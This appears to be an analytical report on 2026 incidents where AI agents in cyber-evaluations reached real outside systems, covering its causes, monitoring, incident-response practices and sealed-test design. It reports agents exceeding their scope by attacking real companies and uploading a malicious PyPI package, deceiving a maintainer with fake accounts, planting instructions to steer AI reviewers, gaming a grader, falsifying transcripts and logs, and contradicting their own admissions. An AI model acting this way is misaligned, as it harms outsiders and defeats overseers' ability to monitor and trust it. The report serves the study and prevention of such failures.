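The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that someone might be testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

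### What the agents took their targets to be

If an agent attacks real people because it thinks they are part of a simulation, correcting that mistake ought to stop it, but an agent that knows they are real needs a different remedy. In July Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It withdrew the claim in September, admitting that it had relied solely on what Claude said it believed. AISI had been more cautious in August, when it said it couldn't be certain when its agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

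The three main incidents involved different errors. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as in scope because it was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better instructions would probably have helped in that case.

After losing its practice target, the unreleased research model used roughly 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to a separate copy of the model, which judged 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet. The original model had judged only 31% of it that way during the incident.

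This is also the model that stopped after it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic restarted it from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions are closely linked, a model that has once decided to continue might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case. When the researchers wrote into the model's reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time, so it could act on that fact but rarely reached it unaided.

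Anthropic is most worried by Mythos 5's behavior in the run that put a malicious package on PyPI. Separate copies of the model judged 79% of the evidence from that run to be a sign of real systems, but during the run the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, adding realistic details to what it saw. The details raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them.

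One change did work. When Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This seems to contradict AISI's finding that 16 clarifications had no effect.

Timing may explain much of the difference. In another set of replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had since worked for three turns. AISI put its clarifications in a summary, after which the model worked for up to 50 turns, and by then the malicious code was ready to submit. Anthropic put its flat statement immediately before the decision, when the model had not yet committed to a plan. Neither team has tested this explanation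 directly. If it is right, a statement of scope at the start of a 30-hour run gives weak protection.

### Why OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face

Belief in a simulation is a much poorer explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, found that within four hours OpenAI's agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents broke in to learn how that program worked. The investigators' view differs from early coverage, including an article in The Decoder, which reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

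An agent that looks for the software that grades it understands at least that someone is testing it and that parts of the test exist elsewhere. It is less clear whether the agents understood that they were harming a company outside the test. One agent decided not to take part and, in its reasoning, called another agent's activity malicious, so the message board contained enough information for at least that agent to object.

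The set-up contributed too. OpenAI had left a weak package service in use after the June warning, and it had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. OpenAI chose that training before the evaluation began, and even the best-engineered test environment would not have undone it.

Nobody has found evidence that the agents in any of these incidents had a purpose of their own. AISI says its agent acted to complete its task, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. According to The Decoder, METR has called on developers to log misbehaviour and, for the worst incidents, to ask what "motives" lay behind it and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives.

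### What a transcript can prove

A transcript shows what information reached an agent and what the agent did next, provided nobody has altered the record. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. The agent's written reasoning is harder to use, because an agent can act on something it never writes down, and it may write a justification for something it was going to do anyway.

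Questioning the model afterwards doesn't establish whether the agent or the test set-up was to blame. Anthropic paused the PyPI run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. Some of these answers contradict each other, so at least some can't have been honest reports of what the model believed.

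Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the tool's output suggested that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

Misleading reasoning also affects the monitors meant to catch an agent's misbehaviour. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads transcripts after a run, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

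Anthropic also seems to have become less sure that the problem is confined to hacking tests. In September it thought this behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. By October it described the underlying failures as "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

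AISI and Anthropic each have an interest in the answer, since AISI designed the July test and Anthropic built the model. Anthropic's later findings count for more because they go against its own first account. AISI has not used the model's failings to excuse its own set-up, and writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. METR is to review the transcripts from both organisations.

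### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner test would give one model the same task from the beginning and vary three things: whether a permitted solution exists, whether the instructions explicitly forbid acting on outside systems, and whether the surroundings look real or simulated. That makes eight versions of the task, or 800 runs if each version is run 100 times.

The most informative version would have a permitted solution, a clear prohibition and realistic surroundings. If AISI's mistakes caused the July behaviour, out-of-scope actions should almost disappear in this version. If they continue, the agent is at fault in a way that careful instructions can't fix. Comparing all eight versions would also show whether the conditions interact. For example, a prohibition might work well only when the agent has a permitted way to finish. Even a model that never went out of scope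 in 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%, or around 15 out-of-scope runs in an evaluation of 500.

The studies of 2026 cover parts of this design. AISI and Anthropic both varied the explicit limits and the signs that the situation was real, but mostly in replays that began after the agent had gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because the earlier text shows it misbehaving. Anthropic came closest to varying whether the task could be solved, in a replay that gave the research model permission to give up. The model had a command for ending a broken task and a promise of no penalty. This small change to the set-up removed most of the temptation, and the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target had disappeared.

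The hardest part would be making the surroundings convincing. A responsible evaluator can't let the agent attack strangers' systems, so the "real" version has to be a simulation too, and models such as GPT-6 Astra already notice when they are in one. One way round this would be to recruit organisations willing to be attacked and put their actual systems within the agent's reach but outside its stated scope. The evaluator would still have to block the agent's access to everyone else's systems.

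## How managing a test differs from managing a product

Anyone planning a test of an AI agent has to decide what the agent may reach, who will watch it and when to stop it. A company that sells an agent makes the same decisions under different conditions, and the US government has published separate advice for each. In May 2026, US security agencies and those of four allies issued guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, reassessing them as threats change and keeping people in charge of them. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that this guidance applies particularly to unreleased agents "with reduced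 safeguards".

The table compares a typical hacking test with a typical agent in customers' hands.

| | Hacking test | Product in use |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards present | The evaluator often switches filters off | Filters and usage monitoring stay on |
| Knowledge of the model | Incomplete, since finding out is the purpose | Test results plus a record of real use |
| Who is exposed | Nobody, unless the agent gets out; then strangers | Customers, and the people they deal with |
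| Network access | The evaluator can choose it for each run | Customers' tasks often need the open internet |
| Monitoring | The evaluator can read everything, but every agent looks like an attacker | A few bad sessions hide among a huge number of ordinary ones |
| Authority to stop | Stopping delays the results | Stopping cuts off customers |
| Restart | Can wait for an explanation | The company wants service back quickly |
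| Evidence kept | Potentially the whole run, the model and the environment | Records of changes, and limited records of customers' use |

The evaluator has to make up for the missing filters with tighter limits elsewhere, and it also knows less about the model. A company selling a product has pre-release test results and a growing record of real use, so it can start with a few customers and add more if nothing goes wrong. An evaluator testing a new model has at best the record of an older one, which may be a poor guide. For example, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated challenges.

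Customers have accepted the product's terms and know whom to complain to, although the people those customers deal with may not. Products also run at a larger scale than tests. A fault that appears once in a million sessions will almost certainly not show up in a test of 100 runs, but it will appear about once a day in a product with a million sessions a day. Product companies therefore spend much of their effort on rare faults. In a hacking test, however, a fault can be common and each run can do a lot of damage.

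The evaluator's clearest advantage is in network access. It designed the task, so it can list in advance every address a legitimate solution requires. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that customers use to plan holidays or research suppliers.

An evaluator can also use a much more sensitive monitor than a product company can. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless sessions, a test of 100 runs loses about one run, but a product with a million sessions loses 10,000 and annoys many users. In a hacking test, though, attacking is the task, so the monitor has to flag attacks on the wrong target rather than all attacks.

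An evaluator who stops a test normally loses a few days' work. Stopping a product can itself do harm, so companies have to plan for it. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to security incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate "without breaking production" and the consequences of doing nothing. Evaluators have a different problem when several organisations share a test. The developer can withdraw the model, the evaluator can end the runs and the supplier can disconnect the network, but each may wait for the others unless they have agreed who decides.

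A company that has had to shut down its product loses money every hour, so it often restores the last working version and investigates afterwards. An evaluator can leave a test off until it understands the failure, though it may be tempted to hurry to meet a release date.

Product teams tend to record changes better than evaluators do, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* urges evaluators to adopt the habit. But evaluators can keep a much fuller record of what the agent did, because a sealed test contains no customers' private data. That changes once the agent gets out of the test, because the transcript may then contain strangers' passwords and email addresses.

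### Seven practices, from access to restart

The first seven of the ten practices in the October guidance deal with running the test itself, and the last three with informing affected parties, the government and the public.

Practice 1 covers technical controls. NIST, NSA and CISA start from least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent looking for a file in a simulated company doesn't need access to the evaluator's email or the machines running other tests. Besides the allowlist and single-use machines, the agencies want agents to communicate only through intended channels. They also want evaluators to find and block any way an agent could keep working after the test, such as copying its own parameters elsewhere or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. An evaluator should write a policy for responding to each foreseeable failure and use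 software to enforce it.

These controls depend on one another. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that in AISI's July test, agents in separate sandboxes began sharing a GitHub account after one posted its access token on a public notepad. An allowlist that excluded both sites would have stopped the sharing, but single-use machines would not have, because the shared material sat on someone else's servers.

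A company selling an agent usually can't restrict it to a short allowlist without making it useless. The company would instead give the agent separate, limited credentials for each customer and require a person's approval before the agent spends money or publishes anything.

Practice 2 is about preparing people to respond. The agencies recommend deciding in advance what counts as an incident and how serious it is, rehearsing the response, and bringing in outside auditors. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the June alert. If a written rule had said that a run ends whenever an agent takes administrator control of a system, they would not have had to decide. The agencies have left a common severity scale for future work, so for now each evaluator has to write its own.

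They also tell evaluators to give outsiders a way to report incidents. A product company already has a support desk, and its customers know whose product they bought. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it, so a reporting address at OpenAI would have helped only if Hugging Face could have traced the agents to OpenAI.

For Practice 3, monitoring, the evaluator defines each agent's boundary and then watches four layers: the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. National Law Review's summary also mentions canaries, which are decoys placed where no agent should go. For example, an evaluator might leave a convincing but useless password on a system outside the range and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries it. Canaries are useful because they don't depend on interpreting what the agent was thinking.

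Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that those four layers leave out identity records, which show the account or access token behind each action. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that people at NIST's May workshop worried that identity monitoring, like other traditional tools, may not capture an agent's unauthorised actions. Both points are sound. An agent that uses a legitimate token may look normal in an identity log, so the evaluator needs the other layers too. And an agent that opens a new account at GitHub may leave its clearest trace in GitHub's records, which the evaluator doesn't hold. A product operator would rely more on identity records, because its agents act through customers' accounts and it may have no right to read everything those customers do.

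Practice 4 is to check the monitors. Agents should have no access to monitoring software or its logs, and people and AI systems should try to defeat the monitors before anyone relies on them. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's output, so the agencies advise treating that output as a possible attack on the monitor. This precaution is reasonable given what happened in July. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined eight of AISI's runs besides the worst one. In five of the eight, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer.

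A product operator tests its filters too, but mainly against customers and outside attackers, and it normally treats its own agent as something to protect. Whoever runs a capability test also has to treat the agent as a possible attacker.

Under Practice 5, the evaluator should preserve as much of the model, its environment and the logs as an investigation needs, including records of actions the software blocked. This evidence matters because, as ExecutiveGov notes, AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident. The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them. Anthropic had its own model review 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and a second review by another developer's model would have been useful.

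A product operator would keep its change records and a limited history of use, and delete customers' data on a schedule. Evaluators must also consider privacy. The National Law Review summary advises organisations to work out, before an incident, how to reconcile the evidence they plan to keep with their privacy duties.

Practice 6 is shutdown. The evaluator should automatically stop the affected agent, pause similar ones, cancel every credential the agent reached and remove whatever it left behind. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They also warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services, ExecutiveGov reports. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want a shutdown policy for when a monitor breaks down or someone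 tampers with it, since nobody would then know what the agent was doing.

If one monitor failed, most product operators would probably suspend a customer's session, disable one feature or fall back on another filter rather than switch off the whole service. An evaluator running a test without filters may have no other safeguard to fall back on.

Practice 7 covers restarting a test after an incident. The evaluator rebuilds its systems from known-good copies, fixes the weakness, and confirms that the monitors, allowlists and stop controls all work. It then replays the incident to find out whether the new controls would have caught it, and records the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the evaluator should avoid a recovery that teaches the model to hide such behaviour. A product operator would usually restore service from an earlier version first and do much of this work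 later.

Replaying an incident can miss new flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents used a flaw they had not used in June, so a replay of the June incident would probably have shown no problem. The evaluator therefore has to search for new ways out as well as close the old one.

### What AISI changed

In AISI's July test, for example, the response was fast but the alert came late. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and Herald Business reports that the alert came at 10:56 a.m. on July 28. AISI therefore took between about 59 and 83 hours to notice the activity, depending on when the agents started. It then stopped every run within one hour. An alert within an hour of the first action would have shortened the activity by about 97%, compared with less than 2% for an instant response to the actual alert.

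The worst attack may have ended because the agent reached its token limit, as XenoSpectrum says it did, and not because of the quick shutdown. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its malicious code accepted.

Other organisations have been slower. Parnes writes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that it went undetected for 72 days. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to the summer's incidents by calling for real-time oversight, and said that detecting them afterwards would not be enough.

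AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, October 1, 2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes, with support from NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. It describes these changes as the first phase of the work.

The first change is that staff now have to justify an internet connection for each test, instead of having one by default. Before the incident, AISI had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI has since cut internet access in its capture-the-flag tests.

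Second, AISI introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. In July, the agent might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had used ordinary connections instead of Tor.

The third change is to test design. AISI now assumes that a capable agent may exceed its remit, and it limits in advance how far the agent could go. Staff also check that they have specified each task correctly and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. XenoSpectrum reports that July's faulty instructions barred the agent from a network it needed to solve the task, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway in seven of the ten runs with this error. There is no matching figure for runs with correct instructions, so it is unclear how many of these attempts the error caused.

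An engineer can check that a test task is possible by solving the range using only the permitted addresses, and can repeat the check whenever someone edits the instructions. This takes little effort and also protects the result, because failing an impossible task doesn't show how capable an agent is. A product company can't vet its customers' requests this way. Some will be impossible, so the company has to make sure that the agent can give up.

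### Matching containment to the risk

AISI already had advice on isolation when the July incident happened. Its Engineering Playbook, a guide for other evaluators, divides testing into five layers. AISI says one of these, "Isolate", concerns running evaluations safely, "matching containment to the risk of the work". AISI's sandboxing guidelines also recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the test. On that principle, a written quiz needs hardly any isolation, a programming exercise needs a disposable machine, and a hacking exercise with the filters off needs a disposable machine and a network whose limits the evaluator has checked.

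The July test met that standard only for AISI's own systems. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI says none of the agents tried to break out. However, according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of the eight further runs Anthropic examined, so AISI would have been unwise to rely on agents not trying. No comparable barrier separated the agents from everyone else's systems. A company can sometimes accept an open connection for a product because its filters also restrict what the agent sends out, but AISI had asked for those filters to be off.

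An international network of government testing bodies completed its first best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026, but containment is not among the listed topics. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities, and running and recording the tests.

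The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, had studied another danger of outside testing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, asked what can go wrong when a developer gives an evaluator access to a closed model, meaning one whose parameters are not public. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Their "Access–Risk Matrix" sets the kinds of access an evaluator might have against the risks that each one creates. "High" means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm, which would otherwise be much harder. "Medium" access helps considerably, and "low" access contributes only indirectly. Some of the ratings are:

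| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Tools, network access and scaffolding | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High |
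| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them. They conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, and that stolen credentials and lingering access make other threats worse. METR (2026), an evaluator, reports that in March attackers stole one of its keys for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. METR found no loss of sensitive information, but treated the theft as a near miss and spent more on security.

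Many of the controls that Hurel and colleagues propose, such as multi-factor login and credentials that expire automatically, would suit an ordinary product with user accounts. Others are specific to testing, such as assessing the evaluator's own security before it gets access. Hurel and colleagues assign the technical controls to the developer, and nearly all the procedures and contract terms to the developer and evaluator jointly.

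The matrix is much less help with the incidents of 2026. It rates tools and network access under only two of its risks, although an open connection let several agents reach strangers. Hurel and colleagues recognise that a model can misbehave without an attacker, but they concentrate on people who exploit access and on accidents. An evaluator could add a column to the matrix for harm the agent does to outsiders. Network access would rate "high" in that column under Hurel and colleagues' definition, because an agent without it would find outsiders much harder to reach.

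### Should 100 runs have the open internet?

Suppose an evaluator plans to run Mythos 5 on a cyber range 100 times with the filters off, and has to decide whether to leave internet access open. In AISI's test, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of scope. At that rate, the evaluator should expect about 21 out-of-scope runs.

A live monitor would catch some of them. Let "catch" mean that it stops the agent before the agent does anything to an outsider. The expected number of out-of-scope runs that remain is then

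100 × 0.21 × (1 − catch rate).

The catch rates in the table are assumptions. The rows show what happens if the 21% rate is wrong. The 11% and 35% rates are the ends of the confidence interval for Mythos 5, and 3% is the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Share of runs that go out of scope | No monitor | Catches 50% | Catches 90% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 11% | 11 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
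| 21% | 21 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 35% | 35 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 0.35 |

At AISI's rate of out-of-scope runs, a monitor that catches 90% of them would miss about two. If the runs were independent, the chance of missing at least one would be 88%. To bring that chance below 5%, the monitor could miss no more than about one out-of-scope run in 410.

The number of out-of-scope runs that get through depends more on the monitor's catch rate than on the uncertainty in AISI's figure. Raising AISI's figure from 11% to 35% roughly triples that number, while lowering the catch rate from 99% to 90% multiplies it by ten. Even a small drop in the catch rate, from 99% to 95%, lets five times as many runs through.

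Real runs are not independent. AISI's agents reused each other's accounts, and a monitor that misreads one run will probably misread similar ones. For a given failure rate, this doesn't change the average number of failures per test, but it bunches them together. More tests would have no failures, and in a few tests many agents would get past the monitor at once.

The starting rate may also be wrong for a particular test. AISI's figure includes runs with faulty instructions and runs in which agents picked up what others had left behind, so a better-designed test might have a lower rate. A different model might also have a lower rate, but the evaluator should be careful about assuming so. The Hacker News notes that AISI did not establish that it had tested Mythos 5 and Sol under matching conditions, which makes the 3% row a rough guide at best. AISI's other five models had no out-of-scope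 runs in 44 attempts, but that is only about nine attempts per model, and a true rate of up to about 7% could produce the same result.

An out-of-scope run doesn't necessarily harm anyone, and AISI found no evidence that its ten out-of-scope runs did. But that was partly because strangers were vigilant, and an evaluator has no right to rely on their vigilance.

Giving fewer runs open internet access would help more than most improvements to the monitor. If 90 of 100 runs use an allowlist and only ten have the open internet, a monitor with a 90% catch rate leaves an expected 0.21 out-of-scope runs uncaught among those ten, the same as a 99% monitor leaves among 100 open runs. A small team could also watch ten runs properly. The other 90 still carry some risk, since an agent may break through the gateway as OpenAI's did, but agents in those runs have far fewer resources to use. AISI's agents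 needed the internet to download tools, which a gateway can supply.

On these figures, the evaluator should not open all 100 runs to the real internet. It could argue for opening ten if the test had to measure something that only the real internet offers and somebody with the power to stop the runs was watching them. Whether the other 90 would be realistic enough is a separate question about measurement.

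The catch rate is the least well-supported number in this calculation. No published trial shows how much live monitors, allowlists or the rest of the seven practices reduce incidents. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that its agents had hacked any third party. That is encouraging, but it can't show that METR's controls were responsible unless METR also reports how many runs had a route to the internet and how the agents behaved in those runs.

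A product company can estimate a monitor's performance partly from real use, because it sees so many sessions. An evaluator would have to stage escapes with a harmless program that tries to leave the range. If the monitor caught 45 of 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, and about 0.7 to 4.6 of 100 open runs with Mythos 5 would still end up out of scope. Showing that the monitor misses no more than one escape in 410 would take roughly 1,200 staged escapes without a miss. Even then, a real agent might be better at avoiding the monitor than the program that imitated it.

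## Whether a sealed test can still measure what matters

Putting 90 of 100 runs behind an allowlist protects people outside the test, but the results also have to apply to real attackers, who can use the whole internet. In the article that Diario TI summarises, Callegari warns that blocking every difficult route in advance can make a system look weaker than it would be under an attacker's control. A model may also behave differently in a sealed test than it would elsewhere because the test looks artificial.

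### What the internet adds to a score

An agent in a sealed test can't look things up as an attacker would, and missing information can lower a score a great deal. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on hacking exercises with different levels of hints. On attacks against websites, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 19.09% of single attempts without a hint and 36.36% when told which web addresses were vulnerable. But on tasks set after an initial break-in, a map of the network did not change the average success rate, and only hints about specific weaknesses helped. An evaluator's hints differ from what an agent would find online, so these figures don't measure the effect of internet access, but they show that an evaluator can supply some of the missing information inside a sealed test.

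Internet access can also make a score too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to answer questions through online research but found the benchmark's answers in a public repository, noted in their reasoning what they had found, and copied them. If a model does better with internet access, evaluators have to read the transcripts before concluding that the sealed test understated its ability.

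More realistic conditions sometimes lower scores. In *WebRetriever* (2026), web agents that had scored well on existing benchmarks did poorly on a wider range of websites. Even with guidance on how to operate the sites, they averaged 29.2%. The best, which used the now outdated Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 45.2%.

An evaluator can add much of the realism that matters without connecting the test to the internet. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that capture-the-flag exercises are too simple and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore builds ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools, which all fit inside a sealed network. The range called The Last Ones has no active defenders, which probably makes agents look stronger than they are. The lack of internet access may make them look weaker, but the two errors may not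 cancel out.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several attempts to measure its effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models towards or away from believing they were in a test. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, although this is only a correlation.

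Test awareness is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and asking it afterwards may suggest the idea. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), an untrained base model mentioned being tested in 6% to 23% of episodes but called essentially every episode a test when asked. *A Model Organism* trained a model to leave a marker in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but to keep that recognition out of its written reasoning. Other researchers can use the marker to check whether their methods detect silent awareness. However, a model trained to hide its awareness may not hide it the way an ordinary model would.

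In a hacking test, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the result in either direction. If the model thinks someone is judging its conduct, it may stay in scope and look safer than it is. But it may attack more freely if it thinks nothing around it is real and therefore sees no victims. An evaluator who records only that the model "suspected a test" can't tell which effect to expect.

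Giving a model live internet access exposes strangers to risk without necessarily convincing the model that it is in the real world. Mythos 5 had real internet access in July and still argued that the maintainer it was deceiving was part of the exercise. A fictional company and a hidden flag look like a test even when the internet connection is real.

### Designs between sealed and open

An evaluator can restrict an agent's internet connection in several ways without removing it. The simplest is an allowlist, which lets the agent reach the software and documentation the evaluator knows it will need but blocks anything the evaluator didn't foresee. If an agent fails after requesting a blocked page, and the evaluator judges that a real attacker would have had that page, the evaluator can add it to the list and repeat the run. This mostly takes staff time.

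An agent could escape through any connection that a test permits. After July, OpenAI kept only a few connections, for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, though they gained only limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched its software and tightened the network.

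Another option is to replace the live web with a copy. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can browse, search and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluation still needs it.

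Testing agents on copies of websites can make results easier to compare. *WebXSkill* (2026), which presents a method for improving web agents, points out that live websites are slow and expensive to test on. Researchers who host their own copies can attribute a difference in scores to the agent rather than to changes in a website. But a copy loses anything that depends on a live response, such as a new page or a person's reply to a message. A missing page may also reveal to the model that it is in a copy.

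An evaluator can fill those gaps by having a language model invent responses. Seah and colleagues found this flexible but inconsistent from run to run, so they wrote their simulated tools by hand. Convincing responses are also hard to produce, and GPT-6 Astra detected the fabrication in most of AISI's simulated challenges. A copy of the web probably costs little per run but a lot to build and keep up to date.

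A monitored gateway gives the agent access to the live web through a checkpoint that can record and block its traffic. The evaluator might let the agent read pages but not open accounts, upload files or send messages. *EverydayBench* (2026) suggests that an agent can still do a good deal of ordinary work under those limits. In the study, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 25 everyday digital tasks, once with web search only and once with the ability to operate websites, and passed 32.0% both times. With so few tasks, a standard statistical test would have missed any difference smaller than 24 percentage points. The tasks also didn't involve hacking, for which accounts and uploads may be far more useful.

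Read-only access is also hard to enforce. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic's agents used link-shortening services to pass information around restrictions. A gateway therefore needs a good monitor and someone on duty, and it will sometimes lower an agent's score by blocking harmless work.

Finally, an organisation can agree to let agents attack its live systems. The test then includes real software and real defenders, which no simulation fully reproduces. But companies that volunteer may have better security than most, so the agent could look less dangerous than it is. A volunteer also can't consent on behalf of its customers, so the evaluator should keep their data out of the agent's reach and use decoy records instead. The parties have to negotiate a contract, have staff ready during the test and repair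 any damage.

A sealed range with the necessary tools already installed can show whether a model can carry out a long attack. Willing targets are better for testing whether it can beat a company's live defences. Neither test requires giving the model unrestricted internet access.

### The price of not testing

Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on July 23, 2026, and The Indian Express reports that it paused them while it introduced more safeguards. By October, according to UA.News, Anthropic had cut live internet access from all internal evaluations of its agents, a restriction that will remain until it is confident that it can control and track them. It planned to move some evaluations offline and drop others. Although Anthropic would lose whatever the dropped evaluations measured, the offline ones could still provide at least part of their original measurements.

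Pausing tests doesn't pause development unless someone makes release conditional on the tests. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months, until the end of September. During the pause, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test another model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

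Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in August that AISI's incident showed why testing matters. He told The Indian Express that finding and sharing new behaviour like this "is exactly what AISI was set up to do". He has a point, since it is better to learn from an institute that publishes its findings than from a criminal that agents may try to manipulate real people.

The minister's argument supports continued testing, but it doesn't show that the test needed the open internet. AISI's later simulated challenges produced the same kind of attack without involving real outsiders. But the designers knew by then what to look for. Evaluators may not think to simulate a behaviour that nobody has seen, which is the strongest reason to keep some realistic tests. Running those tests on willing targets with closer supervision would serve the same purpose with less risk to strangers.

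Testing also does less good if nobody acts on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A company may have fixed a problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the study can't show that developers ignored 86% of the findings. It also doesn't cover what developers learn from their own private tests. But it weakens any claim that an outside test is worth a risk to strangers simply because it might find something. That claim would be stronger if developers had to respond to what the test found, and the paper recommends formal procedures for that.

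### Who could still afford to test

Good containment takes a lot of computing power, even for OpenAI. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to break its own containment. At the 100-million-token limit that AISI used on The Last Ones, even 200 billion tokens would be enough for 2,000 full-length runs. OpenAI says it has reserved substantial computing power to continue this red-teaming, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

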